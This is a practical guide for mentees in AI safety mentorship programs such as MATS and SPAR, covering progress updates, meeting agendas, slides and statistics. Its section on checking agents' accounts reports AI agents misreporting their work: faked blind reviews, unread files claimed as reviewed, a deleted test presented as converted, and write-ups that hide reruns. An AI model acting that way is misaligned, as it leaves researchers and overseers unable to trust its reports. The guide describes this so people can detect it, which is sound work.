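# How to work with a research mentor in an AI safety program

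## What the mentor provides and what the mentee is responsible for

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many newcomers enter the field through a mentorship program, which pairs a junior researcher (the mentee) with an experienced one (the mentor) for a project of about three months. The mentor usually has a full-time job at an AI company, a university or a nonprofit, and can spare an hour or two a week.

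MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is full-time and held mostly in person in Berkeley and London. It planned its summer 2026 cohort for 120 mentees, whom it calls fellows, and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The cohort described in MATS's *Autumn 2026* ran for ten weeks and finished on December 4, and MATS has scheduled the next one for twelve weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, mentees commit 40 hours a week and should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack. Each mentor or team of mentors leads a "stream", a group of mentees working on related problems. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time and remote. For its spring 2026 round, from February 16 to May 16, SPAR offered more than 130 projects at 5 to 20 hours a week and asked for no previous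 research experience. Its mentors commit between 2 and 10 hours a week, and SPAR looks for mentors about as experienced as a late PhD student or a MATS mentee.

Mentors and former mentees in these programs often recommend "managing up". This means that the mentee takes responsibility for making the relationship with the supervisor work, by providing the information, proposals and requests the supervisor needs in order to help.

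### How scarce the mentor's time is

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. He has worked with about 60 MATS mentees, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. His stream begins with a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, about 8 of whom go on to twelve weeks of research. MATS kept this format for summer 2026 (MATS, 2025). In the research phase, mentees work in pairs, and Nanda meets each pair for 1.5 hours a week.

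Over twelve weeks that comes to 18 hours. If each member of the pair works 50 hours a week, together they put in 2 × 50 × 12 = 1,200 hours, or about 67 hours for every hour with the mentor.

The 50-hour week is an assumption. At the 40 hours MATS asks for, the ratio of mentee hours to mentor hours is 53 to 1. This calculation also leaves out Slack messages, so the real ratio is somewhat lower. Some mentors give more time. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who run a MATS stream called Team Shard, each meet every mentee for about 45 minutes a week, so a mentee working 50 hours gets one mentor hour for about every 33 hours of work. In SPAR the ratio can fall much further because the mentees work part-time. A mentor who gives five hours a week to three people working ten hours each spends one hour for every six of theirs. At SPAR's minimum of two hours a week, the ratio for the same team is 15 to 1.

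Programs cannot easily fix this by recruiting more mentors. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that a major bottleneck for technical organizations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise. Each can take on only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Using the hour well can also help the mentee's career. According to the same interviews, employers lack the resources to train people, so they rely above all on references from researchers who have worked directly with a candidate. A mentor's endorsement is also required to enter the MATS extension, which provides a further 6 to 12 months of funded research.

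### What a supervisor can add in an hour

Nanda explains that a mentor can be useful in an hour or so a week by supplying research taste, or judgement about which problems, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing. Coding and running experiments take up most of the time in research, so that hour would be nearly worthless if the mentor spent it helping with code. Taste takes years to acquire, because feedback on any one decision is slow and poor, but a mentor who has it can apply it to a mentee's project in very little time.

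Nanda says he helps mentees pick a good problem, rank promising directions and recognize dead ends. He also helps them design experiments, which includes thinking of other explanations for a result and judging when the evidence is strong enough. He can also point them to papers and techniques they have missed. Some mentees benefit from a light-touch manager who gives them validation, accountability and clarity. Past mentees have told him that he is good at finding holes in their work and generating ideas, that he expects independence, and that he can be blunt.

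The mentor's help depends on details that the mentee has. After a week of reading a model's outputs, the mentee knows which examples looked odd, which setting was a guess and which run crashed, but the mentor doesn't know any of this until the mentee mentions it. A mentor may need only a minute to see that a striking result has a dull explanation, but only if the mentee has brought the examples that show it. The work is therefore divided more by who knows what than by rank, and the mentee is responsible for everything that requires close knowledge of the project, including running it, noticing problems and deciding what the mentor should see.

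Other supervisors divide responsibilities differently from Nanda. A biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offered strategic direction but warned applicants, "I will not debug code." A relatively junior MATS mentor said in 2023 that code reviews were an advantage they could offer over busier senior people.

### What owning the project means

"Own the project" is common but rather vague advice. In 2024, Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has mentored in MATS, made it more specific by listing what his strongest collaborators do and roughly weighting each item. The list is meant for fast, experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability, and he would change the weights depending on a person's role. He called some of the criteria a very high bar. He had only recently begun to meet some of them himself after five years of research, but he thought most people could reach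 a good level on them with 6 to 18 months of practice.

Perez gives getting ideas to work quickly a weight of 70%, with 45 points of that for speed of implementation. In his example, mentor and mentee agree on an idea one day and the mentee reports the next day whether it worked. A mentee who is doing very well has more results than fit in an hour's meeting and must choose the ones that matter for a decision. The mentee is responsible for the size of the experiment as well as its implementation. They look for the smallest test that would settle the question, avoid designs that leave everyone waiting for a long run, and ask for help without embarrassment when they notice the work has slowed. The other 25 points are for getting things to work once they have been implemented. When a method fails, the mentee finds out why, tries a fix, and then picks a sensible next step without waiting for the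 meeting. Perez judges this by whether he would have endorsed the week's decisions had he been there.

Driving the direction of the project carries 20% of the weight, split evenly between daily choices and the larger direction. Daily choices include which question to answer next and which metric to use. The mentee brings a ranked proposal for the coming week, ideally one good enough that the mentor can approve it as is. For the larger direction, a mentee who suspects that the project could answer a more important question writes down the argument, calls a discussion, or builds a quick prototype without asking first.

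Clear communication gets 5%. The mentee is responsible for writing messages and making plots that the mentor can understand quickly, with little back and forth. The last 5% covers doing dull work that the project needs, taking feedback well, being open about problems, and telling the mentor what they could do better.

Managing up counts for more than the 5% Perez gives to communication, because he includes much of it under other headings. Asking for help early counts towards speed, and proposing next steps counts towards direction. Still, given his weights, excellent reports on very little work would not impress him.

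### What has changed since coding agents

Perez gave the most weight to owning the implementation, but he wrote before AI agents did most of the programming, and they have changed this responsibility more than any other. A mentee on Team Shard in early 2026 used Anthropic's Claude Code for all his coding. He could supervise two agents on separate experiments, but when he tried four, all four experiments had critical logical flaws because he could not keep them in his head. He also found that the agent would claim to have run a blind review of a dataset after putting the name of the behaviour it was looking for in the file name. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that owning the implementation now means checking the agents' work more than writing code, and a mentor with an hour a week does not have time to do that checking.

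Mentors still care about speed. Arthur Conmy, a former MATS mentee now at Anthropic, calls fast execution "highly important" in *Arthur Conmy*, MATS's description of his current stream. He also values a sense of the right next step, but finds it easier to steer a project himself than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast. The people MATS interviewed also still preferred researchers who execute quickly on an established agenda. They expected that to change within two to five years, with less demand for junior technical work and more for taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. They already saw junior engineers accepting AI-written code uncritically, while senior engineers caught and corrected the bad design. They considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

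*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of admissions data, deserves caution because it names no author or organization. In three cohorts, applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had roughly no correlation with how mentors later rated their work. Only admitted applicants were rated, and most of them had good scores, so this suggests that mentors notice other things beyond a certain level of coding skill, not that coding skill is irrelevant. In summer 2026, interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. Mentors' ratings on four separate dimensions mostly rose and fell together, with one overall impression accounting for 60 to 70% of the variation. Perez's percentages are therefore useful as a list of things to practise, but few mentors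 are likely to score mentees that way.

### Who chooses the project

Mentorships differ most in how much of the research direction the mentee sets. With people on their first research project, Perez usually sets the direction himself and judges them mainly on execution. SPAR builds the same arrangement into its format by having mentors propose projects that mentees apply to.

MATS streams differ in how much say mentees have over their projects. In an autumn 2026 stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assigned the direction and left the tactics to the mentees. In Anthropic's stream, researchers pitched projects at an opening session, and mentees had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project became its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. The biosecurity mentor who would not debug code gave mentees wide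 latitude to define a project, subject to agreement that it was useful and viable.

Team Shard is near the far end. Its mentees in early 2026 spent about five of the twelve weeks exploring, running small experiments until they found a project that excited them. One of them, the mentee with the four flawed experiments, thought that most teams took between zero and two weeks. In a ten-week cohort, five weeks would be half the program. This exploration gives mentees practice at the skill that employers told MATS they find scarce. Those employers also complained that three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, so a mentee whose project was assigned has reason to make some visible decisions within it.

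A mentee who is free to choose a project also has to decide how ambitious to be, and experienced researchers disagree about this. In the comments on a 2023 post about choosing mentors, one argued that beginners overrate hard projects and would learn more from repeating a published experiment with better analysis. Another replied that new graduate students at top computer science programs underrate hard projects, though he agreed that many early MATS mentees had been too ambitious.

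### Questions to settle in the first week

Mismatched expectations about all this cost people time. In Raymond D's *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* (2023), written after a summer in MATS, the author describes mentees who wavered at the start because they were waiting for direction, while their mentors wanted them to find their own and had not always made that clear. Others had wanted freedom and received a ready-made project. Raymond D lists the ways in which mentors differ, to help applicants choose one. The list serves equally well after the choice, as a source of questions for the first meeting:

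1. Does the mentor want someone to implement experiments, someone to help develop the mentor's own agenda, or someone who will find a new question? If the mentee is to choose the project, by what date, and does the mentor have a veto?
2. What form does the mentor's time take? Besides the length of the meeting, this covers how quickly the mentor answers messages, and whether the mentor will comment on drafts or look at code.
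3. Who else can help? Some mentors work in groups or have assistants. One autumn 2026 mentor expected a postdoc or PhD student to give feedback about once a week.
4. What would count as good progress halfway through, and at the end? Some mentors expect a publication and others are far more relaxed, and a mentor can be strict about one aspect of the work and easygoing about another.
5. Will the mentor volunteer criticism, or wait for the mentee to ask? Without an answer, the mentee cannot tell whether silence means approval.
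6. On which subjects is the mentor's advice most reliable, and whom could the mentor introduce for the rest?
7. If the two work in different places, how will the mentor find out that the project has stalled? Distance makes it easy to hide problems, and Raymond D thinks it very natural to want to. It also led the author's own team to treat their mentor as a boss awaiting reports, when they could have had more of a collaborator.

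Mentors who commented on the post encouraged people to ask. One guessed that many mentors do not volunteer this kind of information but will share it if asked. A few items on the list are awkward to ask a mentor about directly, such as how encouraging they are and how well they keep professional boundaries in Berkeley's close-knit social scene. For those, Raymond D recommends sending the mentor's previous mentees a short message with specific questions.

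## Reporting progress and problems between meetings

In early 2026, the mentees on Team Shard presented their experiments every Thursday morning and had just under an hour to discuss them. The mentee who had tried to supervise four agents at once valued the precise feedback, but he often found it a little soul-crushing to learn that he had spent a full day on something that could never have worked. He might have avoided this by sending his mentors a few lines about his plan before he started.

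Perez asks the people he supervises to post a short update in the project's Slack channel after every full day of work, covering what they did last, what they will do next, and any blockers. This is his default for junior collaborators, and he is open to other arrangements.

### Last, next and blockers

Under "last", the mentee reports what they worked on and how it went, including experiments that failed. Perez counts an experiment as a win if it teaches the team something about the problem. In *The Value of Weekly Reports*, Keshav of the University of Cambridge says doctoral students should also record dead ends because they may later have to justify in a paper why they did not take a particular approach.

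The "Next" part of an update is where a mentor can save the most time, because the mentee has not yet done that work. Perez wants mentees to include ranked next steps with every result they post on Slack, as they do in the weekly meeting. This also gets them feedback on their judgement.

Perez's definition of "blockers" includes fear, uncertainty, doubt and anything else that slows the mentee down. A mentee whose experiments run smoothly still has a blocker if they suspect that the experiments don't answer the question. *Managing the Work*, a lesson on running small teams, teaches a nearly identical format of progress, plans and problems, where problems include those that might arise. Team members read each other's progress and plans beforehand and use the meeting to discuss the problems. The lesson warns that people leave the problems column blank if they expect others to see a problem as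 a sign of incompetence.

Perez says he wants updates this often so he can notice when someone is spending time on the wrong thing or is more stuck than he expected. Without them, he would mostly have to wait for the weekly meeting to find out. He can skim the updates quickly, so they are useful even when he doesn't reply. A mentee therefore shouldn't take his silence as approval, and one who wants his opinion should tag him and ask.

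### Why each message needs its full context

Perez may take one to seven days to answer on Slack. He works on many projects and has often forgotten the details of the experiment he last discussed with a mentee, and other people in the channel may never have heard them. One or two missing details often make a result impossible to interpret. If he has to ask for them, he may not see the answer for another 12 hours or more.

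If a mentee posts a graph on Monday evening without saying which model it shows, Perez might ask on Tuesday morning, get an answer an hour later, and not read it until Tuesday night. A sentence naming the model in the original post would have let him give advice in time for Tuesday's work.

The Team Shard mentee found that busy mentors occasionally have free time for Slack. He advises answering a mentor's midweek message immediately, because the mentor is probably still online.

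### A vague update and a better one

Imagine a project on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The mentee wants to know whether a model trained to overpraise bad poems will also start agreeing with wrong arithmetic. After a day's work, they post this:

> I finished the sycophancy fine-tuning run and it looks promising! Agreement went up quite a bit. The control is a bit weird, so I'm looking into it. I'll keep going tomorrow.

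The mentor can't tell what went up, from what level, or what is weird about the control. The only possible reply is a request for more information. Here is the same day's work with the missing details:

> I'm testing whether training a model to overpraise bad poems also makes it agree with wrong arithmetic. I fine-tuned an open 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 overpraised poems, then asked it 300 arithmetic questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. It agreed with the user on 93 (31%), compared with 36 (12%) for the original model and 72 (24%) for a control model trained on 2,000 honest poem reviews. I trained each model once. Claude Code wrote the scoring script, and my own scores matched the script's on 39 of the 40 answers I checked by hand. The attached graph shows the agreement rates with 95% intervals, which are 8–16% for the original, 19–29% for the control and 26–36% for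 the overpraise model. The blocker is that the control accounts for most of the rise, so training on poems may simply have made the model worse at arithmetic. Next, I could (a) ask the same 300 questions without the user's wrong suggestion, which takes an hour, (b) train three more copies of each model, which takes a day, or (c) drop arithmetic and test on opinions. I prefer (a) and will run it tomorrow morning, because (b) would be wasted if the model can no longer do arithmetic. If the model's arithmetic is fine, would you do (b) or (c)?

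The second message takes perhaps ten minutes longer to write, but it shows that the result is less promising than the first message suggested. The trained model is only seven percentage points above the control, and the intervals overlap. A mentor who knows this might suggest a better control or say that arithmetic was a poor choice of test.

The last part is a decision request, because it names the options, the mentee's choice and the reason. Perez finds it easier to rank a list of possible steps than to think of new ones. The mentee has also said what they will do if nobody answers. Option (a) uses few resources and is easy to abandon, so a slow reply would do little harm. Before an expensive or irreversible step, such as spending most of the computing budget, it would be better to wait for an answer or book a call.

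### When to ask for help

*Managing the Work* includes a teaching story about Ren, who spends two days stuck on a software dependency and doesn't mention it because he doesn't want to look unable to handle it. Once his manager, Jess, finds out, they fix it together in thirty minutes. Two eight-hour days are 4% of a ten-week program with 50 working days. For a SPAR mentee working ten hours a week, the same 16 hours would be more than a week and a half of work.

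In 2023, a MATS contractor published a summary of interviews with seven current and former mentors, mainly about the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts. The mentors said that many mentees wasted a lot of time trying to work things out alone and didn't know what to do when they were stuck. The most promising mentees read related work, emailed people, found a relevant online community, or asked other mentees and researchers in Berkeley, which also saved the mentors time. Seven people's recollections are weak evidence, and MATS has since added much more support. But the interviewer asked open questions and was surprised by how often social skills and motivation came up.

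Being stuck is often the best reason to meet with a mentor, but a computer science professor at George Mason University finds that many of his students think it is a reason to skip a meeting. Good news matters less, since it rarely calls for his help. He also counts a clear description of a new problem as progress, so a mentee can ask for help without even a partial solution.

Perez says most people book too few extra meetings. He lets collaborators book time on his calendar whenever they think it would be useful, and promises to tell them if they do it too often, which has almost never happened. He also wants a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, to catch problems that nobody thought to raise in the group. One of his mentees agreed in a comment that Perez's collaborators had booked too few meetings and underrated how much it helps to overcommunicate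 with him. Not every mentor has an open calendar, so it helps to ask in the first week how to request extra time.

The professor also warns that students don't always notice when they are stuck. Written updates help because the mentee can look back through them. If the same item appears under "next" or "blockers" two or three times in a row, the mentee should ask a particular person a direct question about it instead of listing it again.

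### Whom to ask

The mentor is the right person for some problems and a slow route to an answer for others.

| Problem | Whom to ask first |
|---|---|
| A software error or trouble setting up GPUs | Another mentee, or a research manager who offers engineering help |
| Accounts, computing budget or reimbursement | The research manager or other program staff |
| An unclear detail in a published method | One of the paper's authors |
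| Whether someone else is already working on the idea | Other mentees, then the mentor |
| What a result means, what to try next, or whether to give up on a direction | The mentor |
| Difficulty with a collaborator | The mentor, in a private message or call, or the research manager |

Other mentees can help with research questions as well as code. The Team Shard mentee avoided two dead ends because he learned over dinner that other people were already pursuing the same ideas. He also found that many AI safety researchers were on the MATS Slack and happy to discuss their papers.

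Research managers differ in what they can offer. In *About my Job*, a former MATS research manager describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes to check progress, question plans and work out what the mentee needs from the mentor. The help can also include daily written check-ins and a short progress summary for the mentor. Some mentees wanted little more than a brief weekly check-in. The manager, who worked in London, mostly with people in the MATS extension, didn't always need a deep technical understanding of a project to ask useful questions about priorities and uncertainties. Pushing back took a conscious effort, but too much support and too little criticism early on can leave a mentee running uninformative experiments. A mentee can make it easier for the manager to push back by asking for objections to a plan.

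### How much time reporting should take

Written updates take time away from research. Keshav suggests setting aside about an hour a week for a detailed report. That is 2.5% of a 40-hour week at MATS, but 20% of the week for a SPAR mentee who works five hours. Under Perez's rule, mentees write one update per full day of work, not per calendar day, so someone working ten hours a week would write only one or two.

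Perez is also happy for more senior and independent people to have weekly meetings and send occasional messages instead. He will reduce the frequency of updates later in a project if they become too much. He says it is not a huge deal if even juniors would rather not post daily, though he may be able to help them less.

The professor at George Mason asks students for a short written update only if they go more than a week without an in-depth meeting. Less frequent updates make sense there because a wasted week is less than half a percent of a four-year doctorate, but a tenth of a ten-week program. Daily updates are therefore a reasonable default for a full-time mentee at the start of a project, when the direction is least certain.

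SPAR told mentors for its spring 2026 round that it requires regular written reports from mentees to ensure steady progress. An older SPAR page for mentees mentions midterm and final reports, and says that mentees may meet their mentor weekly or every two weeks. In a three-month project, a midterm report arrives after about six weeks, too late to catch a mistake made in the first week. The same page asks mentees to tell their project group about problems as soon as possible. Mentees who meet their mentor only every two weeks have the most to gain from writing between meetings.

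Keshav argues that writing a report also makes up for some of the time it takes, because it exposes gaps in the work, produces text that can go into a later paper, and saves the supervisor from having to begin the meeting by asking what the student has been doing. Mentees can save more time by copying updates from notes they make as results come in, or by asking an AI agent to write the first draft, though using an agent carries a risk.

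### Checking an AI agent's account of an experiment

The Team Shard mentee's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models, often told him that a dataset was good when it wasn't. When he read the examples himself, he found that they barely showed the behaviour he wanted, or talked about it without showing it. Sometimes the agent had only searched for words associated with the behaviour instead of reading the responses. When he gave it a long list of items to check, it often looked at fewer than a tenth.

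The file names that revealed the answer in its "blind" reviews were harder to spot. A reviewing agent's correct guess of the behaviour would look like strong evidence that the dataset worked, and nothing in the summary would show the leak.

More recent models have similar problems. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the record of what they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring the agents to delegate work to subagents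 made them cover more files, but most reviews that remained incomplete were misleading.

The researchers designed these five tasks to demand thoroughness, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much lower rate in ordinary use, with agents severely misrepresenting their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one case, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Even at 2%, a mentee who runs ten sessions a day would expect about one severe case a week.

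Research write-ups can mislead without saying anything false. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which could make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye concluded that a human would need to check all of the AI's research carefully.

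A mentor who sees only the mentee's update can't do this. Before passing on an agent's result, the mentee should:

1. Read a random sample of the raw data and outputs before reading the agent's summary of them.
2. Compare the agent's claims with the record of its actions. If it says it checked 150 responses, the record should show 150.
3. For a blind review, read exactly what the reviewer received, including file names.
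4. Count every run, including the discarded ones, and give the baseline as many attempts as the new method.
5. Search for earlier versions of anything the agent presents as new.

When there isn't time for every check, the mentee should say in the update which results they have verified and which only the agent has reported, so that the mentor knows how much to trust each one.

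## Preparing and leading the weekly meeting

Perez lets the people running the experiments decide what a weekly meeting should cover, because they know best what needs discussing. He sometimes brings his own questions, but not by default, so if the mentee arrives without a plan, there may not be one. Other mentors supply a plan themselves. Benjamin, Jones and Seethapathi (2021), in *How to have productive meetings with busy mentors*, warn graduate students that the mentor usually ends up steering the conversation, even though the student has thought much more about the project. They suggest bringing an agenda or slides as a gentle way to get the conversation the student needs.

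*Tips On Empirical Research Slides* (Chua and Hughes, 2025) gives more detailed instructions for people who run experiments on language models. Chua and Hughes are both former MATS mentees. They agree with Perez on most points, which isn't surprising, since Hughes was working under him when they wrote the guide.

### A plan for sixty minutes

Imagine the sycophancy project a week after the mentee's update. The mentee has asked the arithmetic questions without the user's wrong suggestion, and all the models still get at least 93% of them right. The mentee has also trained three more copies of each model, which makes four trained on overpraised poems and four controls trained on honest reviews. On average, the overpraise models agree with the user's wrong answer 31% of the time and the controls 25%, compared with 12% for the original model. The agenda for the meeting might look like this:

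| Minutes | Topic | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | What we agreed last week, what happened, and today's agenda | 2 |
| 5–20 | Does training on overpraised poems raise agreement more than the control does? | 3 |
| 20–25 | The mentor's first ideas about what to try next | 0 |
| 25–40 | The mentee's ranked next steps and decision request | 1 |
| 40–50 | The current story of the paper, and plans for the rest of the program | 1 |
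| 50–55 | Smaller questions, such as the computing budget | 1 |
| 55–60 | Reading back and writing down what we agreed | 0 |

The recap comes first because, as with written updates, the mentor may have forgotten the details. Benjamin and colleagues advise starting with basics the mentor should already know, so that a very busy mentor doesn't have to admit forgetting them.

Next, the mentee says whether the experiments worked. Chua and Hughes explain that the mentor then knows what to think about. If the experiments worked, the mentor will look for sanity checks, missing controls and ways to extend the result, rather than start debugging as they would after a failure. Here the mentee could say, "The models can still do arithmetic, but I can't tell whether the six-point gap is real." A mentor who remembers the setup can then skip the explanation.

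The agenda lists topics by priority, with the number of slides and minutes for each, so the mentor can see whether there is time to go into detail. Perez finds that people spend too long on whatever comes up early, when there seems to be plenty of time, and then rush or drop the rest. He suggests either planning the time for each item or starting with the most important ones. Mentees who share a meeting should agree beforehand how to divide the time. For a 45-minute meeting, the mentee could cut the main result to ten minutes and discuss the paper every other week.

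The ten minutes on the paper are easy to skip, but the George Mason professor asks his students to spend at least 10 to 15 minutes of every meeting on long-term goals. He says most students otherwise consider these goals only when they have to, and by then it is harder to change course. Chua and Hughes also recommend showing the paper's current story each week and revising it as results come in, because people often leave this too late.

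Much of the week's work won't fit into the hour, and the student doesn't need to cover it all. One academic supervisor tells students that they don't have to prove their productivity in meetings. Benjamin and colleagues advise against going through a draft line by line. The student can summarize its main problems and changes instead. If the agenda is finished early, the student can end the meeting.

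### What a graph needs to show

Perez wants to see plots, tables or other concrete results, because supervisors can notice problems in them that they would miss in a general description. Chua and Hughes want slides to contain the "raw ingredients" of an experiment as well as the mentee's conclusions, which might be wrong. For each graph, they recommend including:

1. The prompt, placed beside the graph so that everyone can see how the mentee measured the result. A long prompt can be shortened, with the full version at the back of the deck. In the sycophancy project, it might be "I think 17 × 6 is 112. Am I right?"
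2. Labelled axes that name the metric and say whether higher or lower is better. Here the vertical axis would be "Agreement with the user's wrong answer (%), lower is better."
3. The value of each bar, so that nobody has to read it off the axis.
4. Error bars, so that the mentor can judge whether the difference might be luck.

They prefer simple bar charts to heatmaps, where people have to trace rows and columns to find a number. A chart should have at most three to five colours, and a slide should show no more than three types of model, usually the model before the intervention, the model after it, and a control. Large plots also stay readable over a poor video connection. The Team Shard mentee spread his results over dozens of slides instead of crowding them onto a few.

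Backup slides at the end of the deck can hold everything else, including full prompts, training details, messy plots and results that arrived that morning. These slides should anticipate the mentor's questions. If training on 1,000 examples had no effect, the mentor will probably ask about using more data, so a backup chart can include a bar for 20,000 examples. Sample responses from the model are also useful, because a percentage doesn't show what the model is doing.

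Chua and Hughes also suggest showing the best experimental setup first and leaving the others in the backup slides. This saves time, but the main slide should still state how many setups the mentee tried, so the mentor can account for the fact that trying more setups makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose a mentee tests ten setups that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

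### Could the difference be luck?

For a proportion such as accuracy or agreement rate, Chua and Hughes use the standard error as a quick check:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the proportion and N is the number of responses. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value, a distance often called the margin of error.

One of their example charts has bars at 51.4% and 41.6%. Suppose each bar is based on 100 responses. The standard errors are √(0.514 × 0.486/100) = 0.0500 and √(0.416 × 0.584/100) = 0.0493. To find the standard error of the gap, the mentee squares both, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 0.0702. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0702 = 0.138, or 13.8 percentage points. That is larger than the 9.8-point gap, so the data are compatible with no difference.

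More responses would narrow the margin:

| Responses per bar | Margins on the two bars | Margin on the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 and ±9.7 | ±13.8 | −4.0 to 23.6 |
| 250 | ±6.2 and ±6.1 | ±8.7 | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 and ±3.1 | ±4.4 | 5.4 to 14.2 |

With 250 responses per bar, the error bars overlap, but the confidence interval for the difference between the two bars excludes zero. People often assume that overlapping error bars mean there is no real difference, so it helps to show that interval on the slide.

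Chua and Hughes call the formula a heuristic because results can also vary with the random seed used in training or the wording of the prompt. Suppose that in the sycophancy project, the four control models agree with wrong answers 21%, 24%, 26% and 29% of the time, and the four overpraise models 27%, 30%, 31% and 36%. The average gap is six points. If the mentee pools all 1,200 answers from each group, the formula gives a margin of only 3.6 points, so the gap looks convincing. But the models within each group differ, and there are only four of them. A t-test that treats each model as one observation gives a margin of about 6.2 points, so the gap might be zero. Training more models would narrow this margin much more than adding questions would.

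### Ranking next steps and thinking of new ones

After presenting the results, the mentee proposes next steps. Perez asks even unsure mentees for a prioritized list. As with written updates, he thinks ranking steps is easier than coming up with them, especially for people who know less about the project than the mentee.

This is a good argument about effort, but the best next step may not be on the list. A mentor who is given three options will naturally compare those three, and may never question a mistaken assumption they all share. The mentee may also miss out on the mentor's own ideas, which can be some of the mentor's best help. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), lists generating ideas among the strengths that past mentees have seen in him.

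One remedy is to ask for the mentor's ideas after showing the results but before showing the list. Minutes 20 to 25 of the agenda are for this. In the sycophancy project, the mentor might notice that "Am I right?" invites a yes-or-no answer, and wonder whether training on poem reviews of any kind has just made the models say yes more often. The mentee could test this in an hour by changing the question to "Am I wrong?", so that a model has to say no to agree with the user. In the decision request below, the mentee plans to spend at least a day on experiments that wouldn't test this.

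Often the mentor will have no ideas at that point, for the reason Perez gives, and the mentee can move on to the list after a minute or two. If the mentor would rather see the list right away, the mentee can include the options they rejected and ask what is missing.

### A full decision request

The mentee's slide for minutes 25 to 40 might read:

> **What should I run first next week?**
>
> The overpraise models agree with wrong answers 31% of the time, the controls 25% and the original model 12%. Honest poem reviews therefore account for most of the rise, and I don't know why. My options, in order of preference, are:
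>
> 1. Train four copies on 2,000 encyclopedia passages (one day). If agreement still rises to about 25%, fine-tuning on almost anything may make this model easier to sway, and our original question matters less.
> 2. Test the existing models on opinions instead of arithmetic (one day). The effect may be larger there, but we still wouldn't know why the controls agree more than the original model.
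> 3. Train six more copies of each model (two days). This would measure the six-point gap more precisely but wouldn't explain the controls' results.
>
> I prefer option 1 because either result would change what we do next. I'd choose option 3 if you think a six-point effect would be worth publishing alone. I decided against a larger model because it would use up our computing budget. Do you agree with option 1, and is there an explanation for the controls' results that I'm not testing?

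The mentor can answer in a sentence, but also has enough detail to disagree. They might think a six-point effect is large enough, or that encyclopedia passages are a poor comparison because they differ from reviews in too many ways.

### Writing down what was agreed

In the last five minutes, the mentee reads back the decisions and adds them to the meeting record, the project's single running document or slide deck. Nanda recommends something similar in a 2022 post about one-off career-advice calls. He expects people to misunderstand some details of anything he says, and he can easily correct them if they repeat it in their own words.

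An entry should include the reasons as well as the tasks, since both people may forget them within a week:

> **We agreed** that on Monday morning I'll ask all the existing models "Am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?" If agreement falls to about 12%, the models have mostly learned to say yes, and I'll rewrite the test before training anything else. If it stays above 20%, I'll train on the encyclopedia passages. **As a stretch goal**, I'll test the existing models on opinions. **My mentor** will introduce me to someone who has worked on yes-or-no bias.

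The George Mason professor also ends meetings by setting goals and a few stretch goals. He often checks the list before the next meeting to see whether the student is falling behind and what they could change. The mentee can copy the list into next week's recap.

Chua and Hughes recommend keeping one deck per project, with the newest slides at the front. The mentor then has only one link to track, and anyone can go back to an earlier result during the discussion. A mentee with several advisers may need a broader record. One academic supervisor asks each student for a master document that links to all their other documents and contains notes from every project meeting, whichever mentor it was with.

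### Slides or a document

Perez asks for slides by default. He says they save people from hunting for results, focus the discussion on where the mentee wants feedback, and hold his attention better than talking alone or a text-heavy document. His second choice is a document of results, though he expects preferences to vary between supervisors. MATS describes a summer 2026 stream on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be untrustworthy. In that stream, the weekly hour includes going through the mentee's research log.

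A log is quicker to prepare because the mentee writes it while working, and it preserves details that a slide would leave out. But it is harder to take in during a call, and the important result may be several pages down. Mentees who aren't sure what their mentor prefers can keep a log during the week and copy the three or four graphs that matter into slides. Perez often keeps a log like this himself, adding plots and observations as results come in, and uses it in weekly meetings.

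### Reading beforehand or during the meeting

The George Mason professor requires students to put the agenda, figures and questions in a shared space the evening before they meet. He reads them in the morning and adds his own questions and agenda items. He finds that without this preparation, meetings tend to ramble and people tend to forget things they should have brought.

Nanda takes the opposite view in his post on career calls. He finds two one-hour calls with no preparation much less effort than one that needs an hour of preparation, and would ideally read the other person's document during the call, commenting as he goes. He expects fewer people to share this preference. The post is about calls with people he mostly doesn't know and may never speak to again, so it doesn't show how he wants his MATS mentees to prepare for their weekly meetings.

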